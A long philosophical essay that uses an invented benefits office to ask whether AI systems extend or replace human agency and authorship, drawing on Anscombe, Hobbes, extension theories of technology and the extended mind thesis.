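# Whether Advanced AI Extends or Replaces Human Authorship and Agency

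## What the question asks and the notions it needs

People often act through something or someone else, such as an instrument, an employee, a lawyer, or an institution that decides in their name. Philosophers and political theorists have long argued over when the result still counts as that person's own action. Capable artificial intelligence (AI) is a new case because it can take over weighing considerations and writing reasons, which used to be the clearest signs that a decision was somebody's own. A technology *extends* people when it adds to the means by which they carry out aims that remain theirs. It *replaces* them when it takes over a function so that they no longer need to perform it, or so that their performing it no longer makes a difference.

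An invented benefits office can serve as a test case for both words. The office decides claims for income support under rules passed by a legislature, and it can run in four ways. In *calculation*, an officer reads each claim, looks up the records in a database, does the sums on a calculator and decides. In *draft*, an AI system writes a decision with reasons, and the officer edits it or accepts it unchanged. In *sign-off*, the AI decides and the officer approves hundreds of decisions a day. If she approves three hundred in an eight-hour day, she has about a minute and a half for each. In *rule-writing*, the AI also drafts the eligibility rules, which the legislature adopts. A claimant could receive the same letter under all four arrangements. The following sections are about who acted in each one.

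### Agency and the question "why?"

Agency is the capacity to act for reasons and to guide what one does by them. The word also has a very broad sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agency in this sense is virtually everywhere, since whatever enters into causal relations acts on something. A power cut that stops ten thousand households' payments acts on those households in this sense, but it does not act for reasons.

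The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) made that question a test in *Intention*, which defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, separates three things that someone asking "why?" may want. Suppose an officer remarks that all of Thursday's claims are closed, and a colleague asks why. "The screen says so" gives evidence. "The server restarted and closed them" gives a cause. "I wanted them done before the holiday" gives somebody's reason, and only this answer shows that someone closed the claims on purpose.

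The question does not apply when a person replies "I did not know I was doing that", or when her reply shows that she knows of her own movement only as an onlooker would, by watching or inferring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, it does apply when the reply names a goal ahead, a past good or harm that she is repaying, or the spirit in which she acts ("out of curiosity"). It applies even when she answers "no reason". The test is therefore easy to pass, and an officer who refuses a claim on a whim still refuses it intentionally. A claimant can fairly want more than that, namely reasons that actually influenced the decision, and the term *answerability* refers to this stronger demand.

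An action has many true descriptions, and the person may be acting intentionally under only some of them. Anscombe's example is a man who moves his arm up and down, working a pump, filling a house's water tank and so poisoning the people inside. He may also be throwing an odd shadow on the rock behind him, but not intentionally. The intentional descriptions form a series, each giving the purpose of the one before it. The officer in sign-off likewise presses a key to approve a batch, and approves the batch to clear the queue. She is also refusing a widow's claim on the ground that a life-insurance payment counts as savings. She may not know this, in which case her act is not intentional under that description.

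On the view that Anscombe shared with the American philosopher Donald Davidson, an event is an action as long as it is intentional under some description. Someone who turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar has still performed the action of alerting him, because she turned on the light intentionally. *Agents and their actions* disputes this link between action and intention, and argues that some human actions are intentional under no description and that there are inanimate agents. Even if that is right, calling an AI system an agent in this broad sense would class it with acids and rivers, and would not settle whose doing its output is.

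Anscombe saw that a test based on what people know they are doing might seem to give them an easy excuse. Her poisoner might know about the poison but say that he didn't care and was only doing his job of pumping. That reply falls outside the range of answers by which she defines intentional action, and she immediately asks whether a man can settle his intentions just by saying what they are. She had a real case in mind. Anscombe (1956), in *Mr. Truman's Degree*, opposed an Oxford honour for Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and she ridiculed the defence that one cannot hold a man responsible merely because "his is the signature at the foot of the order." The parallel with sign-off is only partial, because Truman knew what his signature would bring about. An officer who opens the widow's file, sees the insurance money and approves the refusal is in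 a similar position on a far smaller scale. An officer who approves the batch unopened lacks that knowledge, though she may well be at fault for leaving it unopened.

Anscombe called a person's knowledge of her own intentional action *practical knowledge*. To consider how far it can extend, she imagined a man who directs a building project he cannot see, purely by giving orders. If all goes well, he knows what is being built because he ordered it, though Anscombe herself raised the difficulty of what he knows when the workers ignore him. This director gives orders for every detail of the work, whereas somebody who hands a task to an AI system gives far fewer. Her practical knowledge covers the goal and constraints she stated, and she has to look at the result to learn the rest, as anybody else would.

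Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, apply the point to an artist who uses an AI tool to draw the arm of a robot in his sketch. If someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he can only say that this is how the AI rendered it, and Zhang and Varshney conclude that his practical knowledge has shrunk. People who work together also have gaps in what they know, but they can defer to one another. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the ship's course, but he can refer the question to the captain, who does. Zhang and Varshney deny that an AI can fill the captain's role, because it has no consciousness and so cannot share a purpose with anyone. That premise is contestable, but the benefits office example doesn't depend on it. Referring a question to someone else helps only if it reaches someone who can answer it. In the calculation case, an officer who cannot explain why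 the savings limit is set where it is can point to the legislators who chose it, but in the rule-writing case the legislators may have nothing to point to except the AI's draft.

The test has exceptions. Speaks discusses someone who tries to make ten carbon copies at once and cannot tell whether it has worked until he checks. If it has, he made ten copies on purpose without knowing he was doing so. People who deceive themselves also act intentionally but are wrong about why, and Speaks sees no reply to this objection. So a person who cannot answer "why?" has probably not acted intentionally under the description in question, and even a sincere answer can be mistaken.

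Autonomy is narrower than agency. A person has autonomy when she governs herself, for instance by acting on motives she endorses on reflection. An officer who applies a rule she thinks cruel because she needs the job acts for a reason but has little autonomy in doing so. People usually call a machine autonomous when it runs without outside control, as a driverless taxi does even though its passenger chooses the destination. The AI industry's term "agentic" is no clearer. In *Learning Agency in an AI World*, an Ivey Business Journal report on an April 2026 conference, the computer scientist Dan Lizotte recalls that the psychologist Stanley Milgram used "agentic state" for the condition of people who simply carry out another person's wishes, whereas many people now take the word to imply autonomy.

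Power, the extent to which someone can determine what happens, also differs from agency. A claimant who writes a careful appeal that nobody opens has exercised agency but had no power. Well-being is distinct from agency too. Sen's *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* treats them as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can subsume the other. If payments arrive sooner under sign-off, the claimants are better off, but whether anyone in the office is still deciding anything remains an open question.

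### Authorship and its objects

Authorship is the relation that a person or group has to something that is their own doing, as opposed to something they merely caused or received. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of his seventeenth-century book *Leviathan*, Hobbes separated performing an act from owning it. The *actor* speaks or signs with authority given by the *author*, who owns the words. An agreement made by an envoy binds the author as fully as if the author had made it himself, but only if it falls within the envoy's commission.

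On Hobbes's scheme, people can be authors of things they neither did nor saw, which appeals to anyone who acts through an AI system. The legislature authorised the office, the office authorised the system, and so the system's refusals belong to the legislature. But Hobbes set limits that make the scheme harder to apply to AI. The commission has to cover the act, and perhaps nobody commissioned a system to count life insurance as savings. Authors also have to be capable of judging. A guardian can act for someone who has lost the use of reason, but that person becomes an author of what the guardian did only if he recovers and judges it reasonable. Hobbes also allowed that people may attribute words and actions to someone "truly or by fiction". A legislature can own a decision in law without having had any part in the reasons for it, and much of the dispute over AI is about whether such a decision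 is the legislature's own doing in any fuller sense.

People claim authorship of four kinds of thing, and the benefits office has examples of them all. The first is an act or decision, such as refusing a claim. The second is a work, such as the letter, whose argument and wording somebody composed. The third is a life. A refused claimant who retrains for a job that the office's software picked for her may wonder how much of her career is her own making. The fourth is a society's laws, including the eligibility rules. Laws are authored by a crowd, and Hobbes held that a multitude cannot be one author, only many, each of whom authorises the common representative and owns only what he commissioned it to do. Being the author of one of these things does not make someone the author of another. For example, an officer may write every word of the letter without having had any say in the rule it applies.

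### Tools, advisers and AI agents

A *tool* in the plain sense, such as a calculator, carries out an operation the user chooses. An AI system that *advises* goes further by supplying a prediction, recommendation or draft that the user did not have, but it leaves the user to act. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people do not usually count systems for recognising handwritten digits or identifying protein structures as agents, because these systems only predict and categorise. An *AI agent* pursues a goal over many steps, choosing the steps and using tools itself. Their example is a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn and has no time to consult anyone in an emergency.

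Chai and Railton prefer a profile to a strict boundary. They list seven capacities that a system can have in varying degrees:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and its options
- having goals and directing resources towards them
- assigning expected values to possible behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour
- planning and monitoring sequences of actions
- learning from the gap between what it expected and what happened
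- doing all this more or less without outside control

A sponge larva looking for a reef and a robotic vacuum cleaner have a low but nonzero degree of agency. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Chai and Railton describe AI systems as already piloting vehicles, making financial trades, regulating potentially dangerous industrial processes, and analysing data to propose diagnoses and hypotheses. People still set most of the goals, while the systems form the sub-goals and carry out the plans.

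None of this settles whether an AI agent has agency in the sense of acting for reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that one may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system wherever doing so predicts its behaviour well. Most defenders of the standard theory of action require the right internal states, however well such ascriptions predict behaviour. At the April 2026 conference, Isam Faik, who studies digital innovation, argued that when people attribute agency to machines, they cede power to them and blur who is accountable. His worry applies to how offices talk about their software, but it is not an objection to a definition that describes only what a system does.

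The same AI model can fall under different headings depending on how an office uses it. It advises when it drafts decisions and decides when it signs them off, though it hardly chooses any steps if it only returns "grant" or "refuse" for each file. It becomes an AI agent when it writes to employers, requests bank statements and works out for itself which claims to investigate.

### Three questions inside one

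"Does AI extend or replace us?" combines at least three questions: who does the work, whose aims the result serves, and who can explain and change the result.

One person's aims can direct work that others do, even where no machines are involved. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, takes from Sen the case of an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because she preferred to avoid it, although they think this lowers her chances. Her preference decides the outcome, though the doctors do all the work. For Pettit, control of this kind requires that people get what they want because they want it, and not by luck. It must also be true that they would have got the opposite had they wanted it, since otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. The arrangement also must not depend on the favour of someone who could withdraw it at will. Such control can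 be what Pettit calls virtual, meaning that the person does not step in while the results suit them, but would review and revise the arrangement if the results stopped suiting them.

These conditions are hard to meet in rule-writing. Suppose the AI drafts a strict savings limit and most of the legislators happen to prefer strict limits. If the system would have produced the same draft for a majority that preferred generous limits, and that majority would have passed it unread, then the rule matches the legislators' preference but was not determined by it. If a supplier can alter the system at will, that raises the problem of favour.

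Whether people can explain and change an arrangement is a further question, although virtual control already depends on both abilities, because nobody revises an arrangement whose failures nobody can detect. Different people may hold the two abilities. An officer in calculation may be able to explain a rule perfectly but have no power to change it, while a legislature can repeal a rule that none of its members understands. *Contestability* concerns whether the claimant herself can force a change.

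| Arrangement | Who does the work | Whose aims the result serves | Who can explain and change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The officer; the machine does the sums | The legislature's, if the officer applies the rules faithfully | The officer explains the decision and can correct it |
| Draft | The AI composes; the officer checks as much as she chooses to | The legislature's, if the AI follows the rules or she catches its departures | The officer, if she has tested the reasons herself |
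| Sign-off | The AI | The legislature's, if the system tracks the rules | The officer can stop a decision but may be unable to explain it |
| Rule-writing | The AI, for the rules as well as the claims | The legislature's, if a different preference would have led to different rules | The legislature can repeal a rule but may be unable to explain it |

The answers need not change together from one row of the table to the next. An officer in calculation who dislikes foreigners and finds fault with their paperwork does all the work herself but defeats the legislature's aims. A well-built system in sign-off might apply every rule exactly as the legislators meant it. It would replace the officer's judgement but serve the legislature's purposes better than she did, though perhaps nobody in the office could explain to the widow why she lost.

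The answer also depends on whose agency the question is about. Sign-off may extend the agency of a minister, who can now carry out in a week a policy that used to take a year. It does so by replacing the officers whose judgement the policy once had to pass through.

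## Technology as an extension of human means

Software that takes over the judgement of a minister's officers and lets her carry out a policy in a week increases what she can do, but it also removes one of their functions. For more than a century, philosophers of technology have described gains like hers by calling tools extensions of their users. Lawson (2017), in *Technology and the Extension of Human Capabilities*, defines an *extension theory* as any theory in which artifacts extend the human organism by replicating, amplifying or supplementing its bodily or mental faculties. The theorists disagree about whether a tool extends an organ, an ability or an intention. This matters for AI because a system that writes decisions resembles no organ and may not be carrying out anybody's intention.

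### Organs, abilities and intentions

The German philosopher Ernst Kapp first developed the idea in full in an 1877 book. *Operations of Culture*, an essay in the journal *Grey Room*, calls the book arguably the first philosophy of technology. Kapp held that people unconsciously transfer the form and function of their bodies to the things they make, so that a hook copies the bent finger, a bowl the hollow of the hand, and the telegraph network the nerves. According to *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (Brey, 2000), Kapp also drew the political conclusion that technology serves individuals and communities only when it projects from human faculties, and that it limits their freedom when its makers design it to fit a system with some higher purpose.

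Steinert (2015), in *Taking Stock of Extension Theory of Technology*, finds Kapp more convincing on how people understand themselves than on where tools come from. For example, William Harvey described the circulation of the blood after thinking of the heart as a mechanical pump, and some cognitive scientists now explain thinking by analogy with computers.

The media theorist Marshall McLuhan dropped the claim about form. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he saw technologies as amplifying or speeding up what people already do, so that clothing extends the skin, the wheel extends the feet and radio extends the ear over long distances. He expected computers to eventually extend consciousness. But he thought that every extension also numbs the faculty it extends. The book's chapter "The Gadget Lover" retells the myth of Narcissus, who took his reflection for another person and became a "servomechanism"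 (a device that follows a signal) of his own image. McLuhan thought that ordinary users also come to serve their tools, as a canoeist serves his canoe and an executive his clock. An officer who works at the pace set by the queue of AI-written refusals would be another example.

McLuhan took his idea of numbing from a theory of stress in which the central nervous system protects itself by cutting off whichever organ, sense or function is causing the strain. He conceded that the medical researchers behind the theory, Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas, had not been trying to explain inventions. His claim is therefore an analogy, and only measurement can show whether people lose the abilities they hand to machines. Steinert suggests that experimenters use McLuhan's idea in this way, by looking for the ability that declines while another improves.

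David Rothenberg argued in *Hand's End* (1993) that a tool primarily extends an intention. Steinert illustrates this with a farmer who puts up a scarecrow, which carries out his wish to keep crows off his field when he isn't there. Rothenberg thought that technology can extend only those faculties that people understand mechanically, and he excluded judgement, morality and the sense of place. AI challenges that exclusion because a system that weighs a claimant's circumstances appears to extend judgement, though Rothenberg could reply that it only produces the kind of text that once took judgement to write.

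Before such systems existed, Steinert noticed that extension theorists had not said whether a device that takes over a mental ability takes over the process or only its result. He proposed defining abilities by their function, so that whatever plays the same role counts as the same ability. By that definition, the office's system extends or replaces judgement if it plays the same role as judgement, and anyone who sides with Rothenberg has to explain what else judging involves.

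### Brey's repair

Philip Brey tested all three theories against ordinary objects. Fishing nets, books and aeroplanes count against Kapp's theory because they don't clearly resemble any organ. One can compare a net to webbed fingers, but anything resembles anything else in some respect. Electric light counts against McLuhan's theory because no human faculty gives off even a modest amount of light. A defender might say that an ioniser and a hand both "transform matter", but Brey answers that such abstract likenesses leave the theory without substance. These examples don't count against Rothenberg's theory, but Brey has trouble seeing how a tool could extend an intention.

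He fixes this by saying that technology extends the *means* by which people realise their intentions. People start out with their limbs, their senses and the mental faculties they can control, and every artifact adds to these means. A person can't reach an apple ten feet up in an unclimbable tree with her body alone, but she can with a ladder. Electric light now fits the account too, because it gives people who want to read at night a means they lacked.

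Some means work only because people agree to treat them in a certain way. Brey takes this point from the philosopher John Searle, whose standard example is money. A dollar bill can buy things because people collectively accept it as a medium of exchange. Similarly, the widow's refusal letter can stop a payment only because people accept that the office has the authority to decide. An AI system can supply the wording of such a letter, but not the authority behind it.

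Brey calls an artifact *complementary* if it adds a function that no human faculty has, as a lighter does. An *amplificatory* artifact shares its function with a faculty, and it can relate to that faculty in three ways:

- It *replaces* the faculty if it makes the faculty redundant for a given purpose, as a car does with the legs.
- It *supplements* the faculty if both perform the function side by side, as clothing and skin both keep the body warm.
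- It *enhances* the faculty if the two work as a unit. A telescope sees nothing without an eye behind it, but together they see farther than the eye alone.

For Brey, replacing a faculty is one way of extending a person. A car extends the driver by replacing the driver's legs. Because a technology can do both, the question of whether AI extends or replaces people has no clear answer until someone specifies what it is supposed to replace. An extension also doesn't have to make anyone more capable. Brey notes that many devices just relieve people of tasks they could do themselves.

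The label also depends on how broadly one describes the task. A calculator replaces mental arithmetic, but Brey describes the user and calculator as a single unit, since the device needs a skilled person who knows which operations to perform and in what order. Both descriptions are true, so a replacement can easily be presented as an enhancement. For example, a supplier could truthfully claim to enhance "the delivery of benefits" in an office where nobody reads the files any more.

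Brey's scheme has a limit that matters more for AI than for cars. He distinguishes people's means from their *will*, the faculty that forms intentions and decides on actions. A car can replace the legs and still extend the traveller because the traveller has chosen where to go. If a machine took over the choosing too, there would be nobody whose means it could extend. Judging a claim involves both means and will. Working out what the rules require is a means to a decision, but deciding what to do when the rules leave room for discretion is closer to forming an intention.

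### Servants and AI agents

Brey counts anything that can serve as a means to an end as a possible extension, including animals and other people as well as artifacts. He imagines a landlord who cannot work out how much rice to plant. The landlord hires an expert, who extends his mental abilities by doing the calculation, and then planters, who extend his physical abilities by planting the rice. A much larger example is what the historian Lewis Mumford called the *megamachine*, a hierarchy of people, animals and equipment that an absolute monarch uses to build pyramids or fight wars. Brey considers it perhaps the largest extension of himself that a human being can attain.

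Steinert objects that Brey's theory has no counterexamples only because its definitions allow none. Anything outside the body that helps a person realise an intention must either add to her abilities or take some of them over, so it must be an extension. Steinert considers this uninteresting rather than false as an account of technology, because it applies equally to servants and oxen. He thinks the idea of supplementing a mental ability is also too broad. A notebook contributes to its owner's thinking, but so does a pacemaker, by keeping blood flowing to the brain, and it would be odd to call the pacemaker a supplement to the intellect. Steinert also asks whether machines that developed desires and interests of their own would stop being extensions or would remain extensions in the sense that servants are.

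This theory is broad, but it still rules out the quick argument that an AI agent cannot be an extension of anyone because it chooses its own steps. The landlord's expert chooses his own method of calculation, but that does not mean the landlord has lost control of his farm.

The theory is much less useful to the landlord when he needs to know whether the expert has served him. Suppose the expert also sells rice and doubles the figure. The landlord wanted the true amount, so the inflated figure realises the expert's intention and not his. By Brey's standard, the expert has failed to extend him. But the landlord hired an expert because he couldn't do the calculation, so he can't tell from the figure whether the expert has cheated him. An office that uses an AI agent to find suspicious claims among a hundred thousand bank records is in the same position. Brey's theory implies that the agent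 extends someone only if it does what that person wanted. It does not explain what would make the agent do so or how anyone would notice if it didn't.

Calling the megamachine an extension of human means involves a different omission, because it describes the arrangement only from the monarch's side. The labourers keep their arms, legs and minds, but use them to carry out the monarch's intentions rather than their own.

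Brey suggests in a note that, because an organisation has no body, it may make no sense to say that artifacts extend it; they only add to the means by which it operates. The benefits office never had faculties of its own. It always depended on its officers' judgement, much as a hotel depends on a porter to keep its front door shut. Brey takes the hotel example from the sociologist Bruno Latour and notes that a mechanical door closer would serve the owner's purposes just as well. An office that swaps officers for software likewise replaces one means with another, so the people whom the software might extend are the officers, the minister, the legislators and the claimants.

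### Tools that change their users

On Brey's account the intentions come first and the tools serve them. Kiran and Verbeek (2010), in *Trusting our selves to technology*, reject this picture. They argue that extension theorists treat people and technologies as ready-made things that merely affect each other, whereas technologies help to make people who they are. Heersmink (2011), in *Defending Extension Theory*, finds five arguments in their paper:

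- Extension theorists treat people and tools as separate kinds of thing and so neglect how closely the two are connected.
- For the same reason they miss what technology does to human existence.
- They treat a smoothly working tool as a neutral link between an intention and its effect, although tools influence both.
- They overlook that a tool hides some things in the course of showing others. A telescope enlarges a small patch of sky and cuts out the rest.
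- They understand trust as mere reliance on a device that works, and do not ask what people become by entrusting themselves to it.

Heersmink rejects four of Kiran and Verbeek's five criticisms of extension theories. He objects that they lump together theories with little in common. Some philosophers, who hold that certain devices literally become part of their users' minds, can hardly be accused of keeping people and tools apart. McLuhan wrote about numbing as something tools do to their users. James Feibleman, another extension theorist, wrote in 1967 that a tool can partly determine the goals people use it for. Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, likewise calls the charge that extension theories separate people from tools baseless, because theorists since Kapp have understood people through their tools as well as tools through people.

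Heersmink shows that many theorists who call technology an extension have also studied how it changes its users. This is a weaker defence of the extension thesis itself, because Brey's version does not explain where a user's intentions came from. Brey leaves open how far people are turning into McLuhan's servomechanisms.

Heersmink concedes that technology shows some things and hides others, the argument that matters most in the benefits office. Suppose the AI system summarises the widow's file as her marital status, her savings and the date of her claim, so that the life-insurance payment stands out. The summary omits her letter explaining that most of the money went on the funeral. The officer reasons well from the summary and refuses the claim. The system has enhanced her reading roughly as a telescope enhances sight, by narrowing it. But an astronomer knows there is more sky outside the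 telescope's view, while the officer may not know the letter exists.

### Extension at other people's expense

Pieper objects that extension theorists look only at a user and her tool, and don't ask whether one person's new capability depends on limiting someone else's. Lawson, for example, distinguishes a petrol engine, which works through its own causal powers, from a dollar bill, which works through social agreement. Pieper replies that an engine keeps running only while other people fuel and maintain it. He mentions AI as a current case, citing critics who point to its rising energy demand and to the low-paid workers who label data and monitor content.

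This objection draws on the work of the anthropologist Alf Hornborg, who argues that the machines of rich regions depend on cheap labour, land and energy from poor ones. He sees technology as a strategy that some people use against others. Pieper contrasts him with the geographer David Harvey, who thinks that machines really do have productive powers, which capitalism misuses and a different society could redirect.

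Pieper is right to raise the question, but depending on other people's work does not always harm them. Spectacles also have a supply chain, and they can help the wearer without harming the people who made them. Finding out who gained and who lost requires examining each case.

When a benefits office automates its decisions, some of the people who lose power may be its own officers. Pieper argues that technology simplifies people's dealings with one another, which makes it easier for some of them to exert power over others. A minister who relied on hundreds of officers had to consider that some might refuse to apply a cruel rule. If the system decides the claims, she no longer has to, so part of the power she gains comes from the officers losing the chance to refuse. The system's supplier gains as well. Brey observes that one artifact can extend several people at once, as a seat belt protects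 the driver from injury and the insurer from a payout. McLuhan worried about private companies controlling people's media and asked, "Who owns your extended eyes?" The same worry applies to any office that rents its decision-making system from a supplier.

### The four arrangements

Calculation fits Brey's theory well. A calculator replaces an officer's arithmetic and a database spares her memory, but she decides which sums to do and what follows from them. She and the machines work as a unit, and they extend the means of the same person whose faculties they relieve.

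The draft arrangement can fall under any of Brey's three headings. If an officer works out her own answer and then compares it with the draft, the system supplements her judgement. If she tests the draft against the file and rewrites it, the system enhances her judgement. If she accepts the draft without reading it, the system replaces her judgement on that claim. All three can happen in one morning with the same software, so the office can only tell which kind of extension it has by looking at how its officers use it.

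Sign-off replaces the officer's judgement on almost every claim. Her approval still matters, but only because it gives a text the status of an official decision, much as a piece of paper has the status of a dollar bill. Almost anyone with the right authority could press the key. The arrangement may still extend the minister, or the legislators whose rules now reach more cases, and Brey's theory allows this just as it allows the car to extend the driver. But the car extends the same person whose legs it leaves idle, whereas sign-off leaves the officer's judgement idle and serves someone else's ends.

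Whether an AI that drafts rules carries out the legislators' intentions depends largely on what they wanted before they saw the draft. If they had already decided to protect widows and keep spending under a ceiling, and the AI found rules that did both, it served them as the expert served the landlord, though they may be no better than the landlord at checking the result. If they asked only for fair rules and adopted what they received, the AI realised their intention to have rules, but no intention about the savings limit or life insurance, because they had none. They may come to favour the limit after reading the draft, as people often do with an adviser's proposal. Whether it is then their own aim depends on how they came to hold it, which Brey's theory does not cover because it starts from intentions that people already have.

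## AI as part of its user's mind

Brey distinguishes a person's will from the means that serve it. Some philosophers of mind think a device can become part of the mind that forms the intention, so its user isn't relying on anything outside herself. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gave this view its standard form. Suppose an officer reaches a decision with a language model, a system that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If the view covers AI, her decision could be as much the product of her own thinking as one she reaches by remembering the rules.

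### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to rotate a shape in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often rotate it on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers conclude that this on-screen rotation is part of the player's thinking. They rely on what philosophers now call the *parity principle*, the principle that something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that people would readily call part of thinking had it happened inside the head.

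They then move from processes to beliefs, a step that the philosopher Brie Gertler considers more contentious. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

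1. Whether a piece of information is one of a person's beliefs depends on how it guides what she thinks and does, and not on where it is.
2. Inga's memory of the address is one of her beliefs even when she isn't thinking about it.
3. The entry in the notebook guides Otto in the same way as the memory guides Inga.
4. So the entry is one of Otto's beliefs even while the notebook is shut.
5. The notebook is outside Otto's body, so part of his mind is too.

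A critic can attack the third premise by pointing out that someone could steal the notebook, that Otto can't read it in the dark, or that he has to look at it to learn anything. Clark and Chalmers reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, that she keeps her beliefs while she is asleep or drunk, and that what recall feels like makes no difference to whether someone has a belief. They accept that other cases are less clear than Otto's, and they pick out four features that make his case clear:

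- He rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting the notebook.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

The fourth feature Clark and Chalmers list in "The Extended Mind" is that the person consciously accepted the information at some point in the past. They think it is arguable whether belief requires this, since people may be able to acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them, for instance through subliminal perception.

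### Coupled to a mind or part of one

Adams and Aizawa make their objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a proof, but it doesn't follow that the pencil does any of the thinking. Steinert's pacemaker is a similar case.

People who accept this objection can still hold that thinking is *embedded* in its surroundings, meaning that it depends heavily on them. The philosopher Michael Wheeler illustrates the difference between this view and the extended one with a person who solves a jigsaw by moving the pieces around. On the embedded view, handling the pieces helps her think, while on the extended view the pieces are physically part of her thinking, in the same sense as her neurons.

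In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Aizawa's co-author Fred Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind rests on this mistake. The premises above support them, since the third is about how the notebook guides Otto, not just his connection to it. But Adams and Maher think the objection raises a good question about when thinking spreads across a person and a device. They answer that the whole system has to take responsibility for what it means. Otto would presumably do so by crossing out an address that turned out to be wrong.

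Other defenders no longer require the outside part to resemble anything in the brain. *From computers to cultivation* describes this *complementarity principle* alongside the parity principle, with the example of people who use pencil and paper to multiply very large numbers. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Wilson and Clark's description of the inner and outer contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". The principle suits language models, which work very differently from human memory. But the original argument counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind because it does what memory does. A defender who counts a device because it does what brains can't needs some other reason, and "deeply integrated" sounds a lot like "tightly coupled", the target of the joke about the pencil. Complementarity explains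 well why people think with tools, but it is a weaker argument that the tools are parts of their minds.

*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosophers Clowes, Smart and Heersmink for the view that the biggest open questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same whether or not the extended mind thesis is true. Otto's four features are useful even to someone who rejects the thesis, because they distinguish several ways of relying on a device.

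### A language model in place of the notebook

An officer who opens the AI system for every claim can reach it as easily as Otto can reach his notebook, and she consults it as regularly. According to New Scientist, Clark is concerned that people who extend themselves with generative AI and other online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. By his and Chalmers's own standard, though, an occasional outage counts against extension no more than sleep does. A bigger difference is that the address in Otto's notebook stays the same until he changes it. A language model typically picks each next word from several probable ones, so it may answer the same question differently the next time, and its supplier may replace it between uses.

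The model differs most from the notebook on past endorsement. The officer can't have endorsed the draft about the widow, because she hasn't seen it before it appears on her screen. Clark and Chalmers ask whether someone believes the contents of a page before reading it, but they don't answer. If past endorsement doesn't matter, an officer who trusts the system completely already believes whatever it would write if she asked, which is hard to accept. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their criteria, except perhaps for users who were unusually reliant, skilled and trusting. They thought certain files on a person's own computer might qualify. An AI system that only retrieved notes the officer had written herself would resemble those files.

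Language models are more plausibly part of a user's thinking than a store of the user's beliefs. Scrabble players rearrange their tiles to help them find words, and Clark and Chalmers count the rearranging as part of the players' thinking. Similarly, an officer might ask a model for several readings of an ambiguous rule and use them to work out what she thinks the rule means.

The remaining condition, automatic endorsement, counts towards extension, but in someone who uses AI it looks like credulity. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in Canada, in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. The researchers secretly added a word to the saved list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. They treated the file much as people treat their own memories, which made them easy to fool. The experiment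 used lists of words rather than judgements about claims, but it shows how automatic endorsement can make people credulous.

Otto can reasonably endorse a notebook entry automatically because he thought about it when he wrote it. An officer who accepts an AI draft automatically hasn't done that earlier thinking. She could reply that she endorsed the system as a whole after comparing hundreds of its drafts with her own decisions, and that nobody checks their memories one at a time either. I think this is a good reply for ordinary claims but a weaker one for the widow's, because the system's success with common cases is poor evidence of how well it handles rare ones.

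How closely a person is tied to a device is a bad measure of whether their decisions are their own. By the endorsement test, an officer who checks every draft has a less extended mind than a colleague who accepts every draft, but she has a better claim to be the author of her decisions.

Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about both the threats and the promises of AI. In an interview that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Clark predicts that people will get used to extending their minds with more personalised AI, provided that the information "out there" is properly integrated with what the biological core knows. If he is right about human nature, nobody should object to an officer merely because she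 thinks with a machine. But Otto would have relied on his notebook just as naturally if the address in it had been wrong. To extend her mind without becoming credulous, an officer has to learn where her system tends to fail and check its work there.

### Extenders and partners

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) applies the extended mind thesis to AI systems that people use as cognitive tools. An *AI extender*, in the paper's sense, is a dependent part of a larger system, the person with her device, and only that larger system is autonomous. In the paper's notation, A[E] is an agent A whose extender E is part of her, while A+E is an agent paired with a separate system. When A[E] does something, it is the act of one extended agent rather than a collaboration.

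Telakivi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who always runs a navigation app and doesn't question it while things go well. She gets around the city very competently, but without the app her navigation skills would be negligible. Her case fits the question, raised in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, of whether AI improves people's abilities or only enables them to behave as if it had. It is also unclear how much ability such users lose. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) discuss the concern that offloading mental work to devices erodes people's abilities, but also consider whether basic cognitive abilities might be more resilient.

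An extender can affect more than skill. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD whose anxiety attacks sometimes drive him to bully his teammates. He usually tries to resist and occasionally succeeds, with enormous effort. His coach praises the successes and attributes the failures to his condition. Then Ilari gets a smartwatch that detects the physical signs of an attack, buzzes and reminds him of a calming routine. He now behaves well far more often and with less effort. Researchers designed a similar wristband for children in 2010.

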